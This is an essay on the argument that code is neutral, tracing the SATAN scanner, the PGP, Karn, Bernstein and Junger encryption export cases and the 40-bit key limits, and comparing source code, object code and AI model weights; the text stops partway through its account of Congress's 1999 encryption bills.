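# The argument that code is neutral: encryption controls, intrusion-software rules, hacking-tool prosecutions and the release of AI model weights

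## What does it mean to say that code is neutral?

"Code is neutral" is shorthand for a group of arguments that programmers, software companies and civil-liberties lawyers have used since the early 1990s against legal limits on writing, publishing or exporting software. Governments have placed such limits on encryption programs, on tools for breaking into computers and, more recently, on trained AI models. Opponents usually reply that a program does no harm by itself and that what matters is who runs it and why, but they often mean quite different things by this.

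An early example is SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which the security specialists Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote and released free on the internet in April 1995. It probed the machines on a network for well-known weaknesses and reported them, with a tutorial on repairing each one, but did not exploit them. Anyone could point it at a stranger's network, though a good firewall would hide almost everything from an outsider. Farmer and Venema conceded in *What SATAN Is* (1995), posted a month before the release, that "like many tools, it can be used for good and for evil purposes". They added that intruders had long exploited the same weaknesses and already had much more capable tools.

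Many people in the industry were appalled. Paul Cubbage of the research firm Dataquest compared the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses", and the security veteran Donn Parker thought the internet might end up "completely wrecked". Both remarks appear in Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN*, a 2026 retrospective sponsored by a free-speech group. Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, told him to release the program to the company's customers, make it a company product, drop it or leave. He left, as he told Farrow (2014) in *Interview with Dan Farmer*.

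### Five claims under one slogan

Farmer and Venema were making at least three arguments at once, and other publishers of software have added two more.

- The speech claim: code expresses ideas, so restricting its publication is censorship. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, made this claim when he sued the US government in the 1990s over the licence it required before he could publish an encryption program.
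- The dual-use claim: the same code serves defenders and attackers, so no technical definition can single out the harmful kind. A SATAN scan that tells an administrator which machine to repair tells an intruder which machine to enter.
- The user-responsibility claim: the person who misuses a tool is to blame, not the person who made or published it. On this view, if a thief had used SATAN to find a way into a bank, the police should have pursued the thief and left Farmer and Venema alone.
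- The futility claim: people copy code freely and write it abroad, so controls burden only those who obey them. An essay in the policy journal Just Security made this claim about AI, predicting that export controls on open-source models would be "porous and ineffective".
- The defenders' claim: wide release helps those who protect systems more than those who attack them. Farmer expected SATAN to push administrators into closing holes before intruders found them.

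Any one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose someone publishes readable, well-commented code for a program whose only function is to erase a stranger's disk. Readers can learn a technique from the code, so the speech claim has some force, but the dual-use claim has almost none. The dual-use claim was plainly true of SATAN, since both administrators and intruders could run it, but the defenders' claim would still have failed if intruders had attacked machines faster than administrators repaired them.

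The futility claim can also be true when the user-responsibility claim is false, and vice versa. A dealer who sells a break-in program to a man who has just announced a burglary shares the blame, even if refusing the sale would have been futile because the man could have downloaded the same program elsewhere in a minute. When someone misuses an AI model through the developer's own website, the user may deserve all the blame, but control is far from futile because the developer can close the account.

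The futility claim and the defenders' claim are in tension. If everyone who wants a program already has it, publishing it changes little for attackers or defenders. Farmer and Venema's case for publishing depended on intruders having good tools that administrators lacked. That was a reasonable picture of the early 1990s, when Farmer, as he told Farrow, could find nobody with information on how people actually broke into computers.

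The dual-use claim also combines two statements. The first, that the same code serves both sides, is often true. The second, that nobody can therefore draw a technical line, is an inference, and Farmer and Venema's own conduct counts against it. They wrote that they had more intrusive tools, but that giving those to the world at large was not the aim of the project. So they had drawn a line between programs that report a security hole and programs that exploit it.

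### Can an artefact carry values?

Philosophers argue over a broader thesis, that technology as such is morally neutral. Joseph Pitt defended it at length in 2014, and *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) sets out his argument in two premises. The first is that an artefact can embody a moral value only if someone could identify that value empirically from the artefact. The second is that nobody can do this. Pitt takes a value to be an endorsement, by a person or a group, of some preferred state of affairs that moves them to act. On this definition, even a close inspection of a hammer will find steel and wood but no endorsement. Pitt concludes that artefacts cannot embody values.

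Langdon Winner (1980) had argued the opposite a generation earlier in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, where he claimed that people can judge machines and structures for their political qualities as well as their efficiency. His best-known example is the bridges over Robert Moses's parkways in New York, whose design made some places hard to reach by public transport. Historians have since disputed the story. Heyndels replies that this hardly matters to the logic, because Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute that claim.

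Heyndels attacks the second premise instead. A purely physical description of a hammer leaves out what makes it a hammer, which is the purpose somebody made it for. Researchers can find out empirically what a thing was designed for and what it does in practice, and they can identify values from these functions. Metal spikes put on a city bench to stop homeless people from sleeping there are an easy case. Software has easy cases too. An analyst who takes apart a program that locks a victim's files and displays a ransom demand will have no doubt about its function. Heyndels seems to have the better argument, but it concludes only that some artefacts carry values. Pitt could still be right, or nearly right, about many others, perhaps including most network scanners.

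Regulators rarely have to settle any of this, because they act on risks and uses. A government can license the sale of a value-free chemical because a few buyers might make a weapon from it, and it can leave an odious product unregulated. Regulators who classify an item as "dual-use" under export law already accept that it has innocent uses, so a manufacturer who proves this has only proved what they accept. Heyndels also observes that developers can use the neutrality thesis to evade responsibility for the consequences of their work. They would be wrong to do so even if Pitt were right, since a person can be at fault for handing a value-free hammer to someone who is about to attack with it.

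### Source code, object code and weights

What exactly somebody publishes matters more in these disputes than whether it has values, because the law treats different forms of a program differently. Source code is a program as people write and read it. Here is a complete function in the language C:

`int answer(void) { return 42; }`

A programmer can see at a glance that the line returns the number 42. Before a processor can run it, a program called a compiler must translate it into object code, which the University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* describes as a sequence of instructions for the computer's processor. On a common type of PC chip, the result can be six bytes, written as `B8 2A 00 00 00 C3`. The number 42 is still there, as `2A`, but few people could read a long program in this form. Skilled engineers can work backwards from object code to something like source code,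 but the process is slow and loses some information.

Model weights come about in another way. Take a toy spam filter that scores each email by this formula:

score = 1.8 × (uses of "prize") − 2.3 × (uses of "meeting") − 0.5

An email with two uses of "prize" and none of "meeting" scores 3.1, and the filter blocks it because the score is above zero. An email with one use of each scores −1.0 and gets through. The shape of the formula is the model's architecture, and the three numbers in it are its weights. A training program, not a programmer, set the weights by adjusting them over many example emails until the scores came out right. Large AI models work on the same principle with far more weights. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, used a definition of dual-use foundation models that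 starts at tens of billions of weights.

A model's weights and architecture are enough to run it, so many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send questions and receive answers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone may download, run and modify them. NTIA noted that users can retrain such a model, including to strip out its safeguards, and can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. The developer also cannot withdraw the model after publishing it. The French company Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which copies pass directly between users and no single party has control.

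Weights resemble object code because people cannot read either. Alan Rozenshtein (2024) bases a legal argument on this resemblance in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct machines. But object code is derived from an original that a person wrote, while the spam filter's 1.8 came only from training data and a procedure.

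### How an export control works

Export controls require exporters to get government permission before sending certain items abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. About forty countries coordinate their lists of arms and dual-use items through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement.

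An exporter first checks the control list, where each entry describes an item, usually by technical parameters, and has a code, such as 5D002 for encryption software. If an entry covers the item and requires a licence for the intended destination, the exporter applies to BIS. No entry now covers model weights. BIS created one in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce the rule containing it, and formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

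End-use and end-user controls cover items that appear on no list. In the standard cases given by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item bound for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. These controls depend on the customer and the customer's plans, so they apply whether or not anyone can define harmful code. BIS can also tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that it now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the one Commerce sent in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

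Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a Californian company gives controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer working in San Jose on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The rule does not cover object code, so giving the same engineer the compiled program is not a deemed export.

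By contrast, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software and technology from the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on an open website is enough. A company may therefore need a licence to email a controlled program to one customer abroad, but it generally needs none to post the same program for the whole world. The Harvard Law Review essay traces the exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information.

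BIS makes two exceptions, keeping controls on some published encryption software and on files that a 3D printer or computer-driven machine tool can use directly to produce a firearm or its frame. The gun-file exception poses a problem for the dual-use claim, because BIS wrote a technical definition of the code it wanted to control, based on what the file makes and whether a machine can use it directly. Doing the same for a network scanner would be harder, because administrators and intruders run the same instructions and want the same output.

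### Permission to publish, and two levels of scrutiny

If code is speech, requiring a licence to release it resembles a prior restraint, which is a requirement to obtain official permission before speaking or publishing. US judges have long distrusted such requirements. *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a summary by the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China, describes the English system that licensed every printing press until 1695 and quotes the Supreme Court on the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints.

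The presumption is not absolute. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court struck down a scheme that required a state board to approve films before cinemas could show them. According to FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment*, the scheme failed because it gave exhibitors no timely and impartial review. The Court then listed what a lawful scheme would need, including that the censor carry the burden of proof and that a judge decide promptly. An exporter applying for a licence is in roughly the exhibitor's position if the item to be exported counts as expression.

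Judges choose between two tests for restrictions on speech in general. Under strict scrutiny, which applies to rules aimed at the content of speech, the government must show a compelling interest and use what the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech and Press* (2014) calls "the least restrictive means" of serving it. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to rules that burden speech only incidentally, the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and pursue it without needless restriction. A ban on posters about a war would face strict scrutiny, while a noise limit on all loudspeakers would face intermediate scrutiny. The choice of test often decides the case, because judges presume that content-based rules are unconstitutional.

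Code is difficult to sort in this way because it is both a text and a mechanism. A ban on publishing a program that defeats a lock might target the method the program teaches or its use in opening the lock. The ACLU's primer *First Amendment 101* (2026) classes laws that target speech for its function or purpose as content-based, which seems to help software publishers. A government lawyer would probably answer that "function" there means what words do to an audience, not what a processor does with a file. Either way, if a publisher wins on the speech claim, a judge must still apply one of these tests, and the government may pass it.

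### Three tests for each claim

Winning a point doesn't always win the case, which is one reason to ask three separate questions about each of the five claims: whether a court accepted it, whether it changed a rule, and whether events bore it out. The answers can differ. Judges can accept that code is speech and still uphold the control. An agency can drop a rule after hearing that it is futile, whether or not the rule was in fact futile, and agencies seldom give all their reasons. A claim that persuaded nobody at the time may turn out to have been correct.

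SATAN led to no court case and no change in the rules, so the only evidence is what happened after its release, and that evidence is ambiguous. People downloaded more than 10,000 copies within weeks, according to Pessimists Archive, and a month after the release Parker admitted to the *Los Angeles Times* that the disaster had not yet happened. His forecast was wrong, but the defenders' claim also requires that administrators used the tool to make their networks safer than they would otherwise have been. In late 1996 Farmer ran SATAN against thousands of websites and found that many still had unrepaired security holes.

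## Did courts accept that encryption code is speech?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, but by the early 1990s banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted it too. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the United States had two export regimes, with the State Department controlling munitions and the Commerce Department controlling dual-use goods. Most encryption was still on the munitions list, so an American who wanted to send a strong encryption program abroad needed a license from the State Department, under the same rules as tanks.

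The relevant entry, Category XIII(b), covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". It applied to a program because of what the program could do, regardless of who wrote it or whether they charged for it. Officials wanted to protect American agencies' ability to intercept foreign communications. A State Department official told the courts that if encryption spread, foreign targets could more easily keep vital information from those agencies.

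### The PGP investigation and the printed program

Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone with a home computer encrypt messages and files. In June 1991 somebody posted it to Usenet, a network of discussion boards that people in other countries could read. US law treated the posting as an export. Zimmermann maintained that he had not posted it, and The Independent reported that a friend of his had. Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, said in the Irish Times article *Zimmermann case dropped* that Zimmermann "gave it to friends" as a political statement and wanted people to pass it around.

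Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and never charged him. Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, posted the letter in which they said they would not prosecute. They gave no reasons. The prosecutor in charge, William Keane, insisted that the law had not changed and said that anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first". The best-known confrontation of the period therefore produced no court rulings, including on the speech claim.

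Zimmermann's supporters got round the export rules in 1995, when MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The State Department did not treat books as munitions, so anyone could post a copy abroad, where a reader could scan the pages, correct the errors and compile a working program. Volunteers in Europe did this with a later version in 1997. Source code that needed an export licence on a disk could leave the country freely on paper, a distinction the engineer Philip Karn was already challenging when the PGP book appeared.

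### Karn: the book and the disk

In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether it controlled *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with a long section of printed source code for ciphers. Officials replied within three weeks that it did not. He then asked about a disk containing the same source code, and they ruled that the disk was a "defense article". Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times and sued in September 1995.

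He argued that treating the two differently was arbitrary. He also argued that the disk was speech, so the judge should apply strict scrutiny. People could read the code on a screen, he said, and the programmers' comments in it were useful only to people, because a computer ignores them. Finally, he argued that controlling the ciphers was futile because they were either already widely available abroad or so weak that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could break them.

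In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) ruled against Karn on every point. Karn's claim of arbitrariness failed at the outset because Congress had barred judges from reviewing what the executive put on the munitions list. On speech, Richey assumed without deciding that the First Amendment covered source code with comments. In a footnote, he called code without comments "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function". He found that the government controlled the disk to keep encryption from foreign intelligence targets, a reason unrelated to the ideas in the code, so he applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the rule.

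Richey refused to consider the futility claim. The President had decided that the spread of encryption would harm the United States, and Richey regarded Karn's evidence of foreign availability as a disagreement with that foreign-policy judgement, which no court should second-guess. He added that without the rule, foreign intelligence services could obtain more encryption products. Karn had conceded that using the code printed in the book took more time and effort than using the disk, and that was enough to make the distinction between them rational. The PGP volunteers later showed how little the extra effort might matter to determined people.

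The opinion has little force today. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back because the government had changed the rules since the ruling. Karn was still litigating after July 1998, according to a brief by his lawyers at Venable (1998). *Karn* still shows how the government can win even when a judge assumes that code is speech.

### Bernstein: a cipher made from an uncontrolled part

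Daniel Bernstein, the mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, had chosen his program to show a distinction in the munitions rules that he thought absurd. The rules covered encryption but exempted one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a fixed-size number from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. His reason was that anyone can build a cipher out of a hash function. In outline, the sender and recipient each feed a shared secret key into the function and get the same number, say 5. To send H, the sender moves five places along the alphabet and transmits M, and the recipient moves five places back. Using a fresh number for each letter keeps an eavesdropper from spotting a pattern.

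He called his version Snuffle. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one. In June 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials said he did, and eventually applied the requirement to the source code, a set of instructions in English and even his academic paper. They dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued.

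Bernstein argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, in San Francisco, accepted that source code was speech. In December she held, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), that the licensing scheme in the munitions rules was an unlawful prior restraint. But by then the government had moved civilian encryption out of those rules.

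### The government's reply: function, not information

President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 of November 1996 transferred export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. The order stated that encryption software must be controlled "because of such software's functional capacity" rather than "any possible informational value". It therefore forbade officials to treat such software as "technology", the term in export law for technical information. The Commerce Department's new rule in the Federal Register (1996) repeated this reasoning and compared encryption software to encryption hardware. On this theory, encryption software is a machine that happens to consist of text, so requiring a licence for it restricts speech no more than requiring one for a radio.

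Commerce still allowed printed source code to be exported without a licence, though it reserved the right to control printed code that could be scanned easily. This reservation shows a difficulty with the functional theory. If the government may control text because a machine can turn it into a working cipher, it may also require a licence to export a book printed in an easily scanned typeface.

Bernstein amended his complaint, and in August 1997 Patel held that the new rules were also an unlawful prior restraint. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and kept the rules in force during the appeal.

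In May 1999 a three-judge panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) concluded that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations. She relied on sworn statements from experts, which the government had not rebutted. In one of them, Harold Abelson of MIT pointed out that a definition of the square root does not tell anyone how to find one. An ancient method for finding it is to guess, divide the number by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5 and then to about 1.417, close to the true value of 1.414. Abelson wrote the method out as a short program, which a trained reader can follow as easily as the English and with less room for misunderstanding.

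The government replied that source code is functional because it can be used to control a computer. Judge Betty Fletcher answered first that source code cannot control a computer directly, because a compiler must translate it. That is true, but compiling usually takes one command, and the dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, quoted a description of this step as "flipping an 'on' switch". Her second answer was better. She said that code's function does not by itself remove protection for what it expresses. She observed that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that nobody would conclude that officials could then license speech. This seems right, and it shows that functional text can still be speech, but it leaves open how far a government may go in regulating the function.

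The panel decided the case on the licensing procedure, so it did not have to settle that question. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which was hardly a standard. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film-censorship case, those defects made the licensing scheme unconstitutional.

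They also made Clinton's order irrelevant, at least in that case. All three judges agreed that the government's purpose does not matter in deciding whether a licensing scheme is a prior restraint. Suppose a city requires permits for loudspeakers purely to limit noise, but lets the clerk refuse one for any reason. Nobody can tell whether a refusal is about the noise or the speaker's opinions, so the city's good motive is no protection. But if Congress had written a scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and review by a judge, the functional argument would have kept most of its force. The panel expressly left open which level of scrutiny such a control would face. It also noted that a prior restraint may survive where publication would cause direct and immediate harm to national security, but the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would do so.

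Nelson accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but he objected to striking down the whole scheme for that reason, since most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt things and have no interest in reading it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to Bernstein's own work. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the second vote for Bernstein, wrote separately that Nelson had a valid point and that the Supreme Court might wish to take the case.

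### How the Bernstein case ended

The Supreme Court never heard *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug ordered a rehearing before a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. A withdrawn opinion is not precedent, so no judge has to follow Fletcher's reasoning, even if lawyers often repeat it.

According to Bernstein's own list of filings, *Bernstein v. United States*, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the rehearing in January 2000, days after the Commerce Department relaxed its rules on published source code. Both sides then recommended that the case go back to Patel, and it did that April. In 2002 Bernstein filed a new complaint against the relaxed rules, which still required researchers to notify the government when they posted encryption code online. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein before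 the rehearing and let him post Snuffle, but Bernstein's list contains no settlement.

At a hearing that October, the government's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, promised not to enforce several parts of the rules. He told Patel that officials did not want an email every time researchers working together at a conference changed an algorithm. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reported that Patel relied on these promises to dismiss the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could return "if and when there is a concrete threat of enforcement" against him. *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) gave the same account and dated the dismissal to 15 October 2003.

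The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* gives a different date, 8 July 2003, and describes the decision as a summary judgment for the government because Bernstein lacked standing. The two accounts give similar grounds, because a plaintiff has standing only if the law he attacks has injured him or threatens to, and a promise not to enforce it removes the threat. On either account, the government won the final judgment by promising not to enforce the rules against Bernstein. His lawyers complained that it had kept changing the rules to derail the case. The timing gives them some support, since the 1996 transfer came weeks before Patel's ruling on the munitions rules and the 2000 revision came just before the rehearing.

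### Junger: protected, but how well?

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, and he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were controlled. It said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if the text contained controlled software. The government had made the same distinction between Karn's book and disk under the earlier rules.

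Junger sued, and the trial court ruled against him in July 1998. Judge James Gwin held that encryption source code is "inherently functional" because it carries out encryption as well as describing it, and that people mostly export it to transfer that function rather than to communicate.

The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed him in April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000), in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*, compared source code to a musical score, which most of the public cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code, as it protects scores, because code is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. The code's function still matters later, when a judge weighs the government's interest in regulating it.

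For that stage Martin pointed to intermediate scrutiny, the test Richey had applied in *Karn*, but described a more demanding version. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would "in fact alleviate these harms in a direct and material way". National security could outweigh the interest in free exchange, but the evidence so far did not show whether it did. He sent the case back for the trial judge to consider under the relaxed rules of January 2000 and to decide whether Junger could still challenge them.

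The difference between the two judges matters for the futility claim. If a cipher is already on servers in a dozen countries, requiring Americans to get a licence may not alleviate any harm. Richey left that judgment to the President. Martin's version of the test would have required the government to answer the objection with evidence, so a plaintiff who wins on the speech claim may also get a hearing on futility. *Junger* did not get far enough to show whether a judge would really press national-security officials on the point.

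### Kerr's padlock

The law professor Orin Kerr thought Martin's reasoning would protect far too much. In a passage Rozenshtein quotes, Kerr argues that the best way to teach someone how a new kind of padlock works may be to let them take one apart. The padlock is then an efficient means of communicating ideas about padlocks. By the same logic, robbing a bank communicates how to rob a bank. Everything expresses information about itself, so if that were enough for First Amendment protection, the distinction between speech and conduct would disappear.

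Kerr is right about the sentence he criticizes, in which Martin held that source code is protected because it conveys ideas about computer programming. If code conveys ideas only in the sense that people can learn from examining it, then padlocks would be protected too.

The best reply uses a different reason, which Fletcher had given in *Bernstein*: programmers write source code partly for other people to read. Someone can learn how a padlock works by taking it apart, but its maker need not have meant the parts to be read. Source code is written in a language with shared conventions. Its author chooses names for the variables, arranges the steps so that a colleague can follow them and adds comments that the machine ignores. A reader without a computer can learn Abelson's square-root method from his program, or find a mistake in it. Snuffle as Bernstein submitted it could not encrypt anything,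 yet a cryptographer could see from it how to turn a hash function into a cipher. The PGP book was harder to use than a disk, but it was no less readable.

This reply supports a narrower claim than the slogan "code is speech." It covers text that people write for other people to read, which fits Bernstein's paper and Junger's course website well. It is much weaker for a company that exports a finished encryption product to customers who will never read the code, and those were the exports that worried Nelson. Kerr's objection still largely applies to them, because the customers buy the product to encrypt their data.

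### What the rulings left standing

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* attributes the split between the courts to whether each judge saw encryption code as essentially expressive or essentially functional. That describes Gwin and Patel well enough but is incomplete for the other two judges. Richey assumed the code was expressive and upheld the control anyway, while Martin held that it was expressive and still left the government a chance to justify the control.

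EFF, the digital-rights group whose lawyers worked on Bernstein's case, still wrote in 2026 that its challenge in the 1990s had helped to establish that "code is speech". That wording is fair, but *Junger* is the only one of the appellate opinions that survives. It establishes that the First Amendment protects source code, and it binds the federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Judges elsewhere may find it persuasive, as some did the year after the ruling in a dispute over DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs. *Junger* did not strike down any export rule. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the only appellate opinion that did, and Patel's rulings concerned rules that the government later replaced.

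None of the appellate judges decided whether object code is speech. Patel had thought it was, reasoning that the compiled program still contains the text of the source program. Fletcher's panel declined to adopt that view because Snuffle involved no object code and nobody had offered evidence that cryptographers use object code to express ideas. The two forms are also harder to separate than the rulings suggest. Programmers sometimes write in assembly language, which spells out a processor's instructions almost one by one in short abbreviations that a skilled person can read. According to a post on the mailing list Politech, Coppolino promised at the October 2002 hearing that the government would treat assembly language as source code. That helped publishers a little, but it was a lawyer's assurance in one case, and it did not cover the compiled programs that most people run.

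## Why did the United States drop most encryption controls?

Bernstein and Junger sued over source code they wanted to publish. The rule that the Commerce Department issued on 14 January 2000 went much further than either man had asked. It let companies export most mass-market encryption products, including compiled programs, after a single government review. No appellate court had called compiled programs speech. The lawsuits therefore cannot fully explain the change. Software companies, members of Congress and European governments also wanted looser rules, and some American officials had become less committed to the old ones.

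### What a 40-bit limit meant

Through most of the 1990s, the government relied mainly on key length to decide which encryption products could be exported. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) traces the policy from its Cold War origins to its collapse. Diffie and Landau had a stake in the policy, since both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems and Whitfield Diffie had co-invented public-key cryptography, on which online shopping depends.

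Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit cipher has 2⁴⁰ of them, about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996, the National Research Council reported, a student at MIT found a 40-bit key by trying one after another on a single $83,000 graphics computer, at about 830,000 keys per second. Trying all of them would have taken:

1.1 trillion keys ÷ 830,000 keys per second ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

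The student finished in eight, because a search finds the key halfway through on average. A 128-bit cipher has 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion. A billion computers, each a million times faster than the student's, would need about 13 billion years to try them all, which is roughly the age of the universe.

The Council's committee could find no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Customers disliked it, and Diffie and Landau think it can hardly have pleased the NSA either. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it cannot do this well if many of them are encrypted, even weakly.

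A separate limit applied to the public-key methods that a browser and a website use to agree on a message key. These methods rely on very large numbers, which must be much longer than an ordinary key because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possibility. For easy export, the numbers could be at most 512 bits long.

Key length is the kind of technical definition that, according to the dual-use claim, cannot work. Diffie and Landau compare it to classifying guns by calibre, which separates hunting rifles from artillery fairly well. Key length doesn't separate civilian from military ciphers in the same way, because a cipher that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message. Officials had partly conceded this by letting companies export encryption products of any strength if they were only for banking or money transactions. That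 exemption made sense when banks were the main customers for encryption. Once shops of all kinds wanted to take card payments online, it was hard to justify giving a bookseller's customers less protection than a bank's.

### A slow retreat, then a sudden one

For several years the government offered stronger encryption in return for a way to read the encrypted data. In 1993 it promoted Clipper, an 80-bit cipher with built-in government access, but few adopted it. From late 1996 it let companies export products using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher, if they promised to develop systems from which someone could recover the key. In September 1998 it relaxed the rules for 56-bit products generally. By then customers wanted 128-bit encryption, and a strong cipher took no more computing power to run than a weak one.

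American negotiators had one late success in December 1998, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to stop controlling mass-market encryption products with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control anything stronger. Diffie and Landau write that the Clinton administration expected this to last. But on 16 September 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would largely stop using key length to decide what companies could export.

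### What the surveys of foreign products could show

Companies had argued all along that foreigners who couldn't buy American encryption would buy it elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States in June 1999, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain had 139 and Germany 104. At least 167 used ciphers with longer keys than DES. The team had searched the web and trade magazines and posted appeals on mailing lists. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid part of the cost.

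The count is good evidence that people in many countries could write and sell encryption software, but poor evidence of what customers used. An obscure program with a dozen users counted as much as the products of Check Point, an Israeli company with more than 77,000 installations. Most of the 805 were also separate security products, or parts for building them, whereas ordinary people get encryption as part of a browser or an email program. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which the National Research Council cites, had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in.

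A count of products also doesn't measure their quality. Hoffman and colleagues bought or downloaded some of the products and judged foreign and American ones comparable on average, but gave no test results to support this. The National Research Council's committee had looked at the brochures and manuals for some products in an earlier edition of the survey and found serious flaws. One British program recommended a key of at least six characters but accepted a single character, and it ignored the difference between capitals and small letters. With 26 letters and ten digits, there are about 2.2 billion six-character keys. Whatever cipher the program used, a computer working at the MIT student's speed could try all of them in about 45 minutes.

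American products were not obviously better. The committee described a magazine reviewer, untrained in cryptography, who took less than two hours to get into the protected files of four of eight popular American programs.

A foreign product with these flaws is little evidence that a foreign intelligence target could get encryption that would defeat the NSA, but it could still take a sale from an American company. The 1996 government study, as Hoffman and colleagues summarize it, found that customers could not determine a product's real strength and sometimes chose a foreign one over an apparently weaker American one.

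### Lost sales and online commerce

Nobody knew how many sales American companies had lost because of the controls. One trade group put known losses at $160 million for 1993, while another said that $6 billion to $9 billion in revenue was at risk. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It was hard to decide what to count, partly because some sales were lost before a company made a bid. A company that knew it could not get a licence in time might never bid, and a foreign customer who expected delays might never ask it to bid. If a customer rejected an office program partly for its weak encryption, the company lost the sale of the whole program, but the customer might also have thought it too expensive, so it was unclear how much of the loss to attribute to the controls.

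The case of Brokat, a German company, was more persuasive than any of these totals. A 1998 report by a committee advising the Commerce Department, which Hoffman and colleagues reproduce, described how Brokat entered online banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. In about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. So the controls had helped a foreign competitor build a business that went far beyond encryption, although one case does not show how often this happened.

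### Congress, the courts and the agencies

Members of Congress began introducing bills to loosen the controls in 1996. For three years, none had nearly enough votes to override President Clinton's promised veto. In 1999, a bill called SAFE (Security and Freedom through Encryption) passed all five House committees with jurisdiction, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither went any further. Diffie and Landau explain that SAFE was on its way to the House floor when Gore made his announcement, which offered much the same relief. The administration could also change its own regulation later, which it could not do with a statute. They add that Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

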